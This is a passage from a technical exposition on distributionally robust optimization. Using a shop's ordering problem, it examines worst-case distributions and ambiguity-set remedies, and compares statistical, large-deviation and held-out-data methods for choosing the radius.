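With the KL set of radius 0.5, the worst-case distribution for 115 puts only about 8% probability on demands of 110 or more. The shop saw demand that high on four days out of ten. Under the worst-case distribution, four or more such days in ten would occur only about 0.5% of the time, so the records nearly rule it out.

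The Wasserstein worst case is harder to dismiss this way. If demand fell to 20 on one day in ten, ten days of records would include no such day 35% of the time. The shop can reject this distribution only if it knows something else about the business, such as a nearby café's standing order for 60 units a day.

### An implausible worst case can still lead to a good order

Wang, Glynn and Ye, quoted by Das and colleagues, worry that Scarf's rule guards against an unrealistic two-point demand while "performing poorly in more likely scenarios". Das and colleagues reply that the shop is affected by the order it places, not by the worst-case distribution used to choose it. If demand were actually normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best order would be about 117, and ordering Scarf's 115 instead would cost the shop about 0.25 a day.

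There is also a believable distribution for which Scarf's order is exactly right. Das and colleagues extend an older result to demand that cannot be negative. Take the distribution

$$F^*(w)=\tfrac12\left(1+\frac{w-100}{\sqrt{(w-100)^2+20^2}}\right)\quad\text{for } w\ge 52$$

with the remaining probability of about 4% on zero demand. Someone who believed in this distribution would order 115, because F*(115) = 0.8. The match holds for every cost and price. This is a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, cut off at the low end, and its tail is heavy: demand exceeds 200 on about one day in a hundred. Under the normal distribution that happens about once in 3.5 million days. F* has an infinite variance, so it lies outside the very set that produced the order.

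Das and colleagues also tested how much of this heavy-tailed demand must be mixed into an ordinary distribution before the robust order does better than the order designed for that distribution. For the ordinary distribution they used exponential, lognormal and Pareto demand, each with a mean and standard deviation of 50. When the cost is a very small fraction of the price, a small share of the heavy-tailed demand is enough. The test somewhat favors the robust order, because that order is optimal for the heavy-tailed distribution being mixed in.

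The defence is weakest when demand is very variable and margins are thin. Take a shop whose demand has a mean and standard deviation of 50, and which pays 5.10 for a unit that sells for 10. Scarf's worst case is zero demand on half the days and 100 on the other half. An extra unit then brings in 5 on average and costs 5.10, so the robust shop orders nothing. If demand were in fact exponential, an order of 34 would earn about 73 a day. Here the worst case does signal excess caution, because the shop would be ordering nothing on account of a demand pattern it does not believe in.

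### Portfolios that stop using the data

A Wasserstein set can lead to a decision that no longer depends on the data, such as the equal split among assets that a very large radius produces. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn study an investor who divides money among ten assets, with average returns rising from 3% for the first to 30% for the tenth and risk rising too. The investor minimizes the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. A one-point drop in return in one of those worst cases counts once in the first term and 10/0.2 = 50 times in the second.

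If the distance adds up the changes in all ten returns, the certificate is the investor's objective on the records plus 51 × r × (the largest share held in any one asset). This penalty is 51r if everything is in one asset and 5.1r if the money is split equally. As the radius grows, the penalty outweighs the information in the records about returns. In the simulations, with 30, 300 or 3,000 records, the average portfolio moved toward 10% in each asset. The paper proves that this happens whenever the distance is one of the usual p-norms with finite p, and the returns are either unrestricted or limited only in that no asset can lose more than its full value.

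Tsang and Shehadeh see the same pattern with four stock indices. As their model puts more weight on a Wasserstein worst case, the investor ends up with a quarter of the money in each index. One of these has an average return of 4.1%, while another has almost the same variance and an average return of 6.1%. With sets based on the mean and variance, or on total variation distance, the investor instead favors the less variable indices and, for most settings, puts nothing in the 4.1% index.

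An equal split is often a sensible portfolio, and a moderate radius can improve results on new data. But when an investor's robust portfolio is close to equal weights, the radius is determining those weights rather than the records.

### Radii that leave the decision alone

The shop has nearly the opposite problem, because its order stays at 115 for any radius up to 74. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who credit the remark to Vishal Gupta, point out that the radius never changes the decision if the steepest slope of a convex loss is the same for every decision and the uncertain quantity can take any value. They suggest this could explain why the plain sample average does well on such problems.

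Because demand cannot be negative, a large enough radius does change the shop's order. The order stays the same up to a radius of 74 and drops to zero above it.

Raising the radius from 5 to 20 lowers the certificate from 690 to 540 but leaves the order unchanged, so the shop's profit in any outcome is the same at both radii. A manager who looks only at the certificate may think the business is now better protected. The manager can easily check this by solving the problem at several radii and comparing the orders.

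### Robust classifiers that match ordinary ones

Something similar happens in machine learning, with a different ambiguity set. A classifier assigns a label to an example, such as "spam" to an email, and its error rate is the share of examples it gets wrong. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) study classifiers trained to prepare for distribution shift by using the worst distribution within a fixed divergence, such as KL, of the training data.

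Each example is either right or wrong, so the opponent can only move probability from right answers to wrong ones. If the ordinary error rate is e, the worst-case error rate e′ over a KL set of radius r solves

$$e'\log\frac{e'}{e}+(1-e')\log\frac{1-e'}{1-e}=r$$

At a radius of 0.5, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a worst-case error of about 50%, and one with a 15% error rate has a worst-case error of about 59%. The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error until it reaches 100%, where classifiers tie. Below that point, ranking classifiers by either error gives the same order, so the "robust" choice is the classifier with the lowest ordinary error.

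Programmers usually train with a smoother loss than the count of errors because it is easier to optimize. Hu and colleagues prove that this does not help much. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, robust training can produce a classifier that makes the same predictions as the best one for the training distribution. With limited data, a solution of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, and the steeper loss increases sensitivity to outliers. It can still make sense to use the steeper loss when the training loss is also the measure of performance, as in predicting a number.

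These results apply to a radius that stays fixed because the decision maker expects a real shift in the distribution. Duchi and Namkoong, whom Hu and colleagues cite, instead shrink the radius as data accumulate, because they aim only to guard against the noise in a finite sample.

### Remedies and their prices

Each remedy below keeps the radius fixed and changes either which distributions the set may contain or the criterion the decision maker applies to them.

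The easiest change is to limit the range of possible outcomes. Suppose the shop with the café customer is sure that demand never falls below 60. An order of 60 then always sells out and earns 480, whatever the opponent does. Up to a radius r of 26, the order is still 115 and the certificate is still 740 − 10r. Above 26, the shop switches to 60 and certifies 480. Without the limit, the order of 115 could certify only 340 at a radius of 40. Solving the problem with such a limit takes little computation, since Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that it remains a linear program for losses like the shop's. But the limit has to be true. If the café closes and demand drops to 50, the order of 60 earns 380 instead of the certified 480. A limit also doesn't change Scarf's worst case for 115, which already lies within the recorded range.

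**Smoothness.** A Sinkhorn set changes the transport cost so that the opponent pays extra for sending a whole record to a single point. The worst case then scatters each record over nearby values. If ε is the strength of this extra charge and λ is the penalty per unit of distance, as before, the record ξ̂ᵢ spreads out with density proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\ell(\xi)}{\lambda\varepsilon}-\frac{|\xi-\hat\xi_i|}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

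With λ = 20 and ε = 5, the shop's day of 70 becomes a spread of demands around 70. About three-quarters of the spread lies below 70, by 10 on average, and the rest lies above, by about 3. This is much easier to believe than a demand of 20. However, the shop now has to set two numbers and assume that true demand is spread out in this way. A more believable worst case also doesn't by itself show that the order is better. Kuhn and colleagues mention Sinkhorn sets only briefly in their survey, along with sets that require a symmetric distribution or one with a single peak.

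Hu and colleagues fix the problem with classifiers by letting the opponent change only how common each group of training examples is. The user chooses the groups, for example by sorting the examples by label or by where they were collected. The table gives error rates in percent for three of their datasets, with the labels as groups. The last three columns show the worst error over the mixes of groups that a KL radius of 0.5 allows.

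| Dataset | Ordinary error: ordinary training | KL-robust | Grouped | Worst mix: ordinary training | KL-robust | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

On "adult", grouping cuts the worst error by 11 points and adds 3 to the ordinary error. On "satimage", it adds 7 points to the ordinary error without reducing the worst error. The method protects only against changes in the groups the user defined.

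Independence is another kind of structure. Suppose a business suffers only when two independent suppliers are both late, each is late half the time, and the set allows each to be late up to 60% of the time. If the opponent has to keep the suppliers independent, both are late at most 36% of the time. If the opponent can also make the delays coincide, it can add each supplier's extra 10 percentage points of lateness at times when the other is already late. Both are then late up to 45% of the time (25% + 10% + 10%).

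To place a charging station for two drones, Chaouach and colleagues tested an ambiguity set that assumes the drones' positions are independent, using 50 recorded positions of each. Over 30 simulated datasets, 60% of the locations chosen with this set were within 0.3 of the best one, compared with 13% for an ordinary Wasserstein set of similar size. The simulated positions really were independent, which favoured the method. The computation grows quickly with the number of drones, because the nominal distribution combines every recorded position of each drone with every recorded position of the others, giving 2,500 points for two drones and over 300 million for five.

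The shop can also keep its set and judge orders by regret instead of loss. An order's regret under a distribution is how far its average falls short of the best possible average for that distribution. Suppose the set has two members, the ten records and the same records lowered by 20. The best possible average is 740 under the records and 580 under the lowered ones.

| Order | Profit under the records | Profit if demand falls by 20 | Largest regret |
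|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 720 | 580 | 20 |
| 107 | 734 | 573 | 7 |
| 115 | 740 | 565 | 15 |

Ordering 107 minimizes the largest regret. Compared with ordering 100, it lowers the guarantee from 580 to 573 but earns 14 more if the records are right. This suits a shop that would be judged afterwards against what it could have earned, but a shop that might go bankrupt below 580 should order 100. Regret is also harder to compute with a large set, because each distribution in it has its own best order. Adding an order to the list of options can also change which of the others has the smallest regret, even if the shop never picks the new one.

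**Mixing the worst case with the data.** Tsang and Shehadeh replace each distribution Q in the set with the mixture (1 − θ)P̂ + θQ, where P̂ is the empirical distribution and θ is between 0 and 1. The certificate becomes a weighted average of the result on the records and the worst case over the original set. At θ = 0 the shop relies only on its records, and at θ = 1 it solves the usual robust problem.

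With the KL set of radius 0.5, those two extremes lead to orders of 115 and 96. At θ = 0.5 the shop orders 110. That order earns 740 on the records, the same as 115, and raises the worst case over the full KL set from 586 to 594. The order of 96 has a worst case of 604 but earns only 704 on the records. The mixture therefore gains nearly half of the available protection without reducing earnings on the records. However, its certificate of 667 does not hold for every distribution in the KL set, and the shop has to choose θ as well as the radius.

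Tsang and Shehadeh prove that, under mild conditions, some θ makes the predicted optimal cost correct on average, which removes the optimizer's curse from the prediction. In an inventory problem with 1,000 simulated datasets of ten records, mixing in a mean-and-variance set or a Wasserstein set gave a smaller bias than the sample average at every θ above zero. With a divergence set, this was true only up to θ = 0.12. These tests measure the accuracy of the predicted cost. For the quality of the decisions, Tsang and Shehadeh cite a 2022 study by Shehadeh and Tucker on disaster relief, in which a mixed plan was less cautious than the robust plan and worked better after the disaster than the plan based on the sample average.

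## Setting the radius by a statistical guarantee

The shop has so far tried radii of 0.5, 5 and 20 with no reason to prefer one over another. Probability theory can provide a reason by bounding how far a random sample is likely to be from the distribution that produced it. The shop chooses an acceptable failure probability, say 5%, and calculates the radius that achieves it. The radius must be far larger if the set has to contain the true distribution in the other 95% of cases than if only the certificate has to hold.

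### Radii that cover the true distribution

A certificate always holds when its set contains the true distribution, so all that remains is to bound the distance between the records and the truth. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take their bound on the Wasserstein distance from a theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin. For N records of d uncertain quantities, and N not too small, a failure probability of β requires a radius of

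$$r_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,N}\right)^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of the true distribution, which must be thin: the average of exp(‖ξ‖^a) has to be finite for some a above 1. Any quantity with an upper limit meets this condition. (The case d = 2 needs a slightly more complicated formula.)

With ten quantities, the radius shrinks in proportion to N^(-1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. A better proof cannot remove this requirement when the true distribution is continuous. Matching that distribution means spreading probability from the N records over the whole space, and in ten dimensions most of the space is far from the nearest record.

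In return, coverage gives a guarantee that holds for every decision at once. Kuhn and colleagues point out that it doesn't depend on the loss function either. A shop with a covering set could also use it to decide how many staff to hire.

The price becomes clear once someone puts numbers into a formula. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric*, plan the operation of power grids with uncertain wind and solar output. They quote a radius of

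$$r=D\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

where D is the width of the range of possible outcomes. Suppose the shop knows only that demand lies between 0 and 200. With ten records and β = 0.05, the radius is 155. Moving every recorded demand to zero takes only 100, and no distribution between 0 and 200 is more than 116 away from the records. The set therefore contains every possible distribution, the ten days of records count for nothing, and the robust shop orders nothing.

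The formula also doesn't depend on d, the number of quantities, so it can't be right in general when d is three or more, because the distance then shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. Duan and colleagues apply it to one or two quantities at a time.

A better constant reduces the radius somewhat. For a single quantity, the Wasserstein distance equals the area between two cumulative distribution functions, the curves that give the probability of an outcome at or below each level. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) bounds this area by the width of the range times the largest gap between the curves. For N records, a standard inequality limits the probability of a gap above δ to 2exp(−2Nδ²). For the shop this gives a gap of 0.43 and a radius of 86. That is little more than half of 155 but still too large, since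 the shop orders nothing at any radius above 74. A radius of 5 would take about 2,950 records, or eight years of trading, compared with 26 years under the formula that Duan and colleagues quote.

Duan and colleagues call that formula "overly conservative" and replace the range with a measure of spread estimated from the data. For the shop, this lowers the radius to 27 and raises the certificate for an order of 115 to 470, which is what the shop would earn if demand were 70 every day. But the estimate comes from the same ten records, so if they include no really bad day, both the estimated spread and the radius are too small.

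Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using their formula in practice. Its constants come from a proof that covers a whole class of distributions, so the true failure probability is far below β. The formula also gives the same radius whatever the records look like. They recommend tuning the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap.

Simulation can replace the constants if the decision maker is willing to assume a family of distributions. Papagoudis and Boskos draw many members of the family, simulate many datasets from each, and measure the distance from each dataset to the distribution that produced it. They find the radius that covers each member with the chosen probability and keep the largest. In their example, incidents occur on a strip 10 units long and 1 wide, and the family consists of mixtures of three uniform blocks whose weights are each within 0.1 of one third. With 100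 samples and 70% confidence, the ordinary Wasserstein set needs a radius of 0.319. Their version, which has a separate budget for each of three regions, needs 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The guarantee holds only if the true distribution belongs to the family, and 70% is a modest level of confidence.

If the nominal distribution is a fitted model, it can stay far from the true distribution however much data there is. Suppose demand is really 80 or 120 with equal probability and the shop fits a normal curve with the right mean and standard deviation. The distance between the two distributions is 10.7, so a set centred on the curve will always need a radius of at least 10.7 to contain the true one. Zhou and colleagues try to remove this minimum. They take records that the model has not seen and note the percentile at which each one falls under the model. If the model were right, the percentiles would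 spread evenly from 0 to 1. Where they bunch, the model gives those outcomes too little probability. The method learns this pattern and adjusts every distribution in the set to correct it. The radius they prove sufficient then depends on the error in the learned pattern and the number of simulated scenarios, and it goes to zero as the error shrinks and the number of scenarios grows.

Their theorem covers one quantity with a bounded range, and the user has to estimate a bound on the error of the learned pattern. In their test on power outages in Indianapolis, they scaled the radius to the previous twelve months of results, so the test does not show how well the theorem's radius works.

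### Why a set that misses the truth can still give a valid certificate

A KL set centred on the records never contains a continuous true distribution, but its certificate can still hold because the certificate for an order depends only on the order's average profit under each distribution in the set. Suppose true demand is continuous and an order of 115 earns 700 a day on average. No reweighting of ten records equals the true distribution, but the order also averages 700 under many reweightings. If the set includes one of them, its certificate is at most 700, so the certificate holds.

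The question is then how large a radius the set needs to include such a reweighting. Art Owen's theory of empirical likelihood, which dates from 1988, answers it. For any average profit τ, let the profile divergence be the smallest divergence from the records among all reweightings that average τ. The certificate holds if the profile divergence at the true average is at most r. Owen proved that 2N times this quantity approaches a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom as N grows. (A chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of the squares of k independent standard normal variables.) Its 95th percentile is 3.84, so

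$$r=\frac{3.84}{2N}$$

which is 0.192 for ten records.

The usual 95% confidence interval for an average gives the same number. When the radius r is small, the worst average over a KL set is roughly the recorded average minus √(2r) standard deviations. Since 3.84 is 1.96 squared, the amount subtracted at this radius is 1.96σ/√N, which is the interval's margin. Profit on an order of 115 has a standard deviation of 154 over the records, so the margin is 95 and the lower end of the interval is 645.

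The exact KL calculation is close to this. At a radius of 0.192, the multiplier λ is 250. The probability of the day with demand of 70 rises from 10% to 24%, the probability of the day with demand of 140 falls to 4%, and the order averages 643.

For the KL set to contain the true distribution, its radius has to allow for uncertainty in more than one number. If demand can take only the seven different values in the records, the distribution has seven probabilities that add up to one, so six are free. The 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom is 12.59, which gives a radius of 12.59/20 = 0.630. At that radius λ is about 124, the day with demand of 70 gets 42% of the probability, and the certificate drops by 74 a day to 569. In return, the shop gets a set that it could reuse in other problems.

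| Degrees of freedom | Approximate guarantee | Radius | Certificate, candidate first | Certificate, nominal first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The set contains the truth with 95% probability | 0.630 | 569 | 567 |
| 1 | The certificate holds with 97.5% probability | 0.192 | 643 | 641 |
| 1 | The certificate holds with 95% probability | 0.135 | 659 | 657 |

The last column reverses the divergence but still allows only recorded demands. The second row gives 97.5% instead of 95% because Owen's interval has two ends, and a shop that cares only about the lower bound is exposed to error at only one of them. The factor of two in the radius is worth checking, because Kuhn and colleagues print the radius as the chi-square percentile divided by N, which would double the shop's radius and lower the certificate to 604.

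So far the order was fixed, but a robust shop chooses it from the same records. Kuhn and colleagues report that, under suitable regularity conditions, one degree of freedom is still enough for an interval covering the best average result achievable under the true distribution. Henry Lam proved this in 2019 for likelihood sets, and John Duchi, Peter Glynn and Hongseok Namkoong extended it in 2021 to a wider class of divergences. The chosen order does slightly worse than the best achievable result, but in large samples the difference is small compared with the width of the interval. A shop that wants certificates valid for every possible order simultaneously needs a larger radius.

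### How far to trust chi-square radii with ten records

These results are asymptotic in N, so they can fail with only ten records. Suppose the shop loses power on 5% of days and sells nothing, and on all other days it sells its full order of 115. It earns 920 on a normal day and loses 230 on a day without power, so the true average is 862.50. Ten days of records contain no power cut about 60% of the time. Every record then shows a profit of 920, so reweighting changes nothing, and the certificate is 920 at any radius, above the true average of 862.50. If the records contain a power cut, their average is at most 805 and the certificate holds. Its reliability is therefore about 40%, compared with 97.5% under the chi-square limit. With 100 records, the reliability rises to 96%.

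The approximation is less accurate when losses are occasionally very large. It should be better for demand like that in the shop's actual records, which is much less prone to such losses. Lam's proof, which first appeared in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016), relies on the largest loss in the sample growing more slowly than √N, so that no single record can dominate the average. With ten records, one day's large loss can easily dominate it.

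The radius with six degrees of freedom, 0.630, seems somewhat too small. The ten records contain seven demand values, so most values appear only once or twice. If all seven were equally likely, 2N times the divergence would average 7.2 over samples of ten, while the limiting distribution averages 6.

Counting the possible tallies gives a radius large enough for a 95% guarantee. Ten days can divide among seven demands in 8,008 ways. If the truth is at divergence r from a particular tally, that tally comes up with probability at most exp(−10r). The chance that the records are further than r from the truth is therefore at most 8,008 × exp(−10r), which is 5% at a radius of 1.20. With the nominal distribution as the first argument of the divergence, the certificate for 115 at that radius is about 520. This bound overstates the risk, so the smallest safe radius is lower than 1.20. Both radii are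 valid only if the seven recorded demands are the only possible ones, and a shop cannot know that from ten days of records.

### Large deviations

Chi-square radii keep the failure probability fixed while the set shrinks as the number of records N grows. In a 2021 paper, Bart Van Parys, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn instead required the failure probability to fall exponentially, like exp(−rN). They found that the least cautious certificate that achieves this is the worst case over the likelihood set of radius r around the empirical distribution of the records.

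By Sanov's theorem, if the true distribution is P, the probability that N records look like $\hat P$ is roughly exp(−N × KL($\hat P$, P)). Suppose the shop observes $\hat P$ and issues a certificate that would be false under some P whose divergence from the records is less than r. If that P were the truth, records like these would occur with probability greater than exp(−rN), and the certificate would fail each time. The certificate therefore has to hold under every distribution within r. Distributions further away would produce such records too rarely to break the guarantee.

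For a 5% failure probability with ten records, solving exp(−10r) = 0.05 gives a radius of 0.30. The certificate for 115 is then 613 if demand never falls below 60, and 479 if demand can fall to zero.

Sanov's theorem only approximates the probability, and the approximation can be poor at this sample size. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that, for every N, the exponent of such a probability is exactly the sum of the familiar rate and a term that measures how much the event makes the records depend on each other. When there are K possible outcomes, the exponent can differ from the rate of the most likely offending sample by up to K log(N + 1). With seven possible demands and ten records, this bound is 16.8, while a 5% probability corresponds to an exponent of only 3.0.

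For a single order fixed in advance, the correction is much smaller. Suppose a gambler bets a fixed fraction of his wealth each day, at fair odds, that the shop's profit will be above its true average. The certificate from the likelihood set fails only if some fraction would have multiplied his wealth by more than exp(rN). He doesn't know that fraction beforehand, but Thomas Cover showed that if he splits his starting wealth evenly over all fractions, he ends up with at least 1/(N + 1) of what the best one would have given him. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying his wealth by k or more is at most 1/k. The certificate therefore fails with probability at most (N + 1) × exp(−rN), for any sample size and for both discrete and continuous demand.

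With ten records, a 5% limit requires a radius of 0.54. The certificate is 561 if the shop is sure that demand never falls below 60, and 328 if demand could be zero. A shop that chooses its order from the same records needs a somewhat larger radius.

With a constant radius, the set never shrinks. After 1,000 days, a shop that kept its radius at 0.30 would have a failure probability of around exp(−300), far smaller than necessary, but its certificate would still be well below the true average. Kuhn and colleagues note that Amine Bennouna and Van Parys later fixed this by letting the failure probability fall more slowly than exponentially, so that the certificate converges to the true value.

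### Wasserstein radii without the dimension penalty

A Wasserstein set doesn't need coverage either. For an order of 115 its certificate is 740 − 10r, so a radius of 9.5 subtracts the same 95 as the usual confidence interval. That radius is a ninth of the one coverage required, and the resulting certificate of 645 has the same approximate reliability as the KL certificate of 643. Both rely on a large-sample approximation, and both fail in the same way if the shop has power cuts that are missing from the records.

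Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy (2019) base the radius on the robust Wasserstein profile, the shortest distance from the records to a distribution under which the truly best decision would be optimal. If the best order under true demand is 100, lowering the two days with demand of 110 to 100 makes that order optimal for the altered records, at a distance of 2. If the best order is 130, raising the day with demand of 120 to 130 is enough, at a distance of 1. The true best order is unknown, but the theory describes how this distance varies from dataset to dataset in large samples, and the radius is the 95th percentile of that distance.

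With that radius, 95% of the time the set contains a distribution under which the truly best decision is optimal. This guarantee concerns the decision and does not by itself make the certificate a valid lower bound on profit. It is most useful in problems such as regression, where the radius acts as the strength of a penalty on complicated models and the guarantee gives a way to choose it.

Both methods give radii that shrink like 1/√N however many quantities are uncertain, because they concern an average or a best decision rather than an entire distribution. An investor with ten assets faces ten uncertain returns, but the loss on a given portfolio is one number a day, and the error in its average over N days shrinks like 1/√N.

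Rui Gao's 2023 bounds make this precise for finite samples and for many decisions at once. The worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein set is approximately the average loss in the sample plus the radius times the variation of the loss, which Gao measures by its steepest slope or the size of its gradient. Gao proved that the same variation controls the sampling error in the average, so a radius of order 1/√N is enough for the added term to outweigh that error. The rate no longer depends on the number of uncertain quantities, though a richer family of decisions still requires a larger radius.

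A bound can shrink at a good rate as N grows and still be too loose to be useful at N = 10. The simplest finite-sample bound is Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the profit. For an order of 115, profit ranges from −230 to 920, so ten records and a 5% failure probability give a margin of 445. That corresponds to a Wasserstein radius of 45 and a certificate of 295, close to the 328 from the gambler's argument. If the shop can't rule out zero demand, these methods support a floor of only about 300 after ten days. The figure of 643 is higher because it relies on the records to show roughly how bad a day can be.

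Kuhn and colleagues summarize work by Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro on other rates. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√N, its effect becomes negligible compared with the sampling error, and the robust decision behaves like the ordinary one. If it shrinks at 1/√N, the two are of similar size. If it shrinks more slowly, the ambiguity set matters more than the sampling error. A radius chosen for coverage in ten dimensions always shrinks more slowly, so a shop that switches from coverage to a guarantee for one decision also changes how much the ambiguity set affects its robust order relative to sampling error.

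### One distribution for the past and the future

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the records are independent draws from one distribution and that future days come from the same distribution. Ten consecutive days in a heatwave contain less information than ten independent draws, so the formulas give a radius that is too small. Kuhn and colleagues mention extensions of the large-deviation results to some kinds of dependent data, such as data from a Markov process, in which each day depends on the one before.

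A change in the distribution is more serious. If every demand falls by 30, an order of 115 earns 470 a day, so the chi-square certificate of 643 is 173 too high. More records from before the change increase the error. With 1,000 records in the same pattern, the radius would be 0.0019 and the certificate about 730, which is 260 too high. The radius shrinks because the shop has learned more about the old distribution. Protection against distribution shift has to come from a radius that doesn't depend on the number of records.

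## Setting the radius with held-out data

The chi-square radius that gives a 95% reliable certificate from ten records is 0.135, whatever the business's prices or pattern of demand. A decision maker can instead test the decisions from several radii on records kept out of the optimization, using holdout or cross-validation to look for the radius with the best average result, or a bootstrap procedure to look for the smallest radius whose certificate usually holds.

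### Choosing for a good average result

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn describe the holdout method, which has four steps:

1. Split the N records into a training part and a validation part, for example 80% and 20%.
2. Solve the robust problem on the training part once for each radius in a list of candidates.
3. Calculate the average loss of each resulting decision on the validation part.
4. Keep the radius with the smallest average loss, together with the decision and certificate that the training part produced at that radius.

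With ten records, the shop trains on eight days and validates on two. Suppose it uses KL sets and the validation days had demands of 80 and 110. At a radius of zero, the training days lead to an order of 120, which averages 710 on the validation days. Any radius between about 0.02 and 0.14 lowers the order to 110, which averages 730, the best any order can do on those two days. Holdout therefore selects a radius in that range. If the validation days had instead been the two busiest, with demands of 120 and 140, the other eight days would have led to an order of 110 at a radius of zero. Larger radii never raise the order, so none could have improved the result, and holdout would have given the shop no reason to use a positive radius.

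In k-fold cross-validation, the shop divides its records into k equal parts and runs holdout k times, using a different part for validation each time. It averages the k selected radii and solves the robust problem once more with that average and all N records. This takes about k times as much computation as holdout, but it uses every record for both validation and the final decision.

Neither method can size the shop's Wasserstein set, because the radius leaves the order, and so the validation result, unchanged over a wide range.

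### Choosing for a certificate that holds

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the bootstrap when the aim is a given reliability, 1 − β:

1. Draw k resamples of N records each, with replacement. Each resample misses about a third of the original records, which become its validation set.
2. For each resample and each candidate radius, solve the robust problem. Record the certificate, and calculate the decision's average loss on the missing records.
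3. Select the smallest radius at which the certificate is at least as large as that average loss in a share 1 − β of the resamples.
4. Solve the robust problem with this radius on the original N records.

This does work for the shop's Wasserstein set, because each unit of radius lowers the certificate by 10 even when the order stays the same. Suppose one resample contains demands of 80, 90, 90, 100, 110, 110, 110, 120, 140 and 140. The best orders for it run from 120 to 140, and the midpoint, 130, averages 810 on it. The days left out of the resample had demands of 70, 80 and 100, on which an order of 130 averages 573, so the certificate holds only if the radius is at least 23.7. A resample with many slow days may need no radius. With 50 resamples and a 90% target, the shop takes the 45th smallest required radius.

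For an order fixed at 115, this radius is roughly 15, whereas the usual one-sided 90% confidence limit corresponds to a radius of about 6. The bootstrap radius is larger because the days missing from a resample are a small sample, so their average has its own error. In large samples, the gap between a resample's average and the average of its missing records has a standard deviation about 2.2 times that of the gap that matters, which is between the average of all the records and the true average.

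### The ten-asset experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested these procedures on the investor with ten assets, whose objective puts heavy weight on the worst 20% of losses. They took the market model from *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014). Each asset's return is a market factor common to all ten plus an independent part of its own, all normally distributed. Because they knew the distribution, they could calculate each portfolio's out-of-sample performance exactly. They simulated 200 datasets each of 30, 300 and 3,000 records.

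As the radius grew, out-of-sample performance improved up to a critical radius and then worsened, as the portfolio moved toward equal weights. Reliability also rose with the radius, climbing steeply toward 100% near the same critical radius. If this held in general, one radius would give both good performance and high reliability. The two researchers saw the pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it.

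*Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026) reports a trade-off in 500 simulation runs with 10, 100 and 500 records. Small to moderate radii gave the best performance on new data, but larger radii gave greater reliability.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compared the selection methods on 28 candidate radii between 0 and 0.9. With a single 80/20 holdout, the Wasserstein portfolios tended to do better on new data than the sample-average portfolios. Five-fold cross-validation improved performance slightly further and made the certificates considerably more reliable. Tuning for performance could still leave reliability low.

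Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used a bootstrap with 50 resamples to choose radii for target reliabilities of 90% and 75%, and the robust portfolios noticeably exceeded both targets. They suggest that the overlap between resamples biases the radius. They also gave the sample-average portfolio a certificate by adding a constant, chosen with a similar bootstrap, to its predicted loss. The certificate's reliability came close to the targets, so an investor who only needs a valid bound may be able to get one without changing the portfolio.

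All the selected radii shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so going from 30 to 3,000 records made them about ten times smaller. The concentration bound for ten assets would shrink by a factor of only 1.6. In a related experiment, the researchers bounded the probability that a given portfolio would beat the three riskiest assets at once, and the radii shrank even faster. They conjecture that with no decision to optimize, there is no optimizer's curse, and the radius only has to allow for noise.

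### What the average result leaves out

Choosing the radius by the average result alone can miss most of what robustness offers, according to Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*. In their version of the problem, the opponent pays a penalty for moving away from the records instead of facing a fixed limit. A number δ sets the amount of caution, with δ = 0 giving the sample average and a larger δ corresponding to a larger radius. For a reward f and a KL penalty, when δ is small,

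$$\min_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f(x,\xi)]+\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P)\right\}\approx \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[f(x,\xi)]-\frac{\delta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}[f(x,\xi)]$$

A slightly robust decision maker gives up some average reward in exchange for less variance. At first, the loss in average reward is small relative to the reduction in variance. The average is flat at the decision that maximizes it, so a small move of size δ lowers it by an amount proportional to δ². The variance is usually not flat there, so it falls in proportion to δ.

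The same thing happens on a larger scale in the shop's records, where lowering the order from 115 to 100 reduces average profit from 740 to 720 but cuts the variance of daily profit from 23,600 to 11,600. The lower variance matters even to a shop that cares only about average profit, because the average then changes less if the probabilities turn out to be wrong.

Gotoh and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the effect on new data in two applications:

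| Problem | δ | Change in average reward | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying breast tumours, 569 records | 0.2 | +1.1% | −33% |
| Classifying breast tumours, 569 records | 0.4 | About zero | Almost −40% |
| Portfolio of ten industries, 50 months | 3 | −0.07% | −42% |

In the portfolio problem, average reward was highest at δ = 0, so tuning δ to maximize it would give no robustness and forgo the 42% cut in variance. KL confidence sets, sized to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% and 99% probability, were too large. They corresponded to δ of 55, 58 and 63, where the loss in average reward was large.

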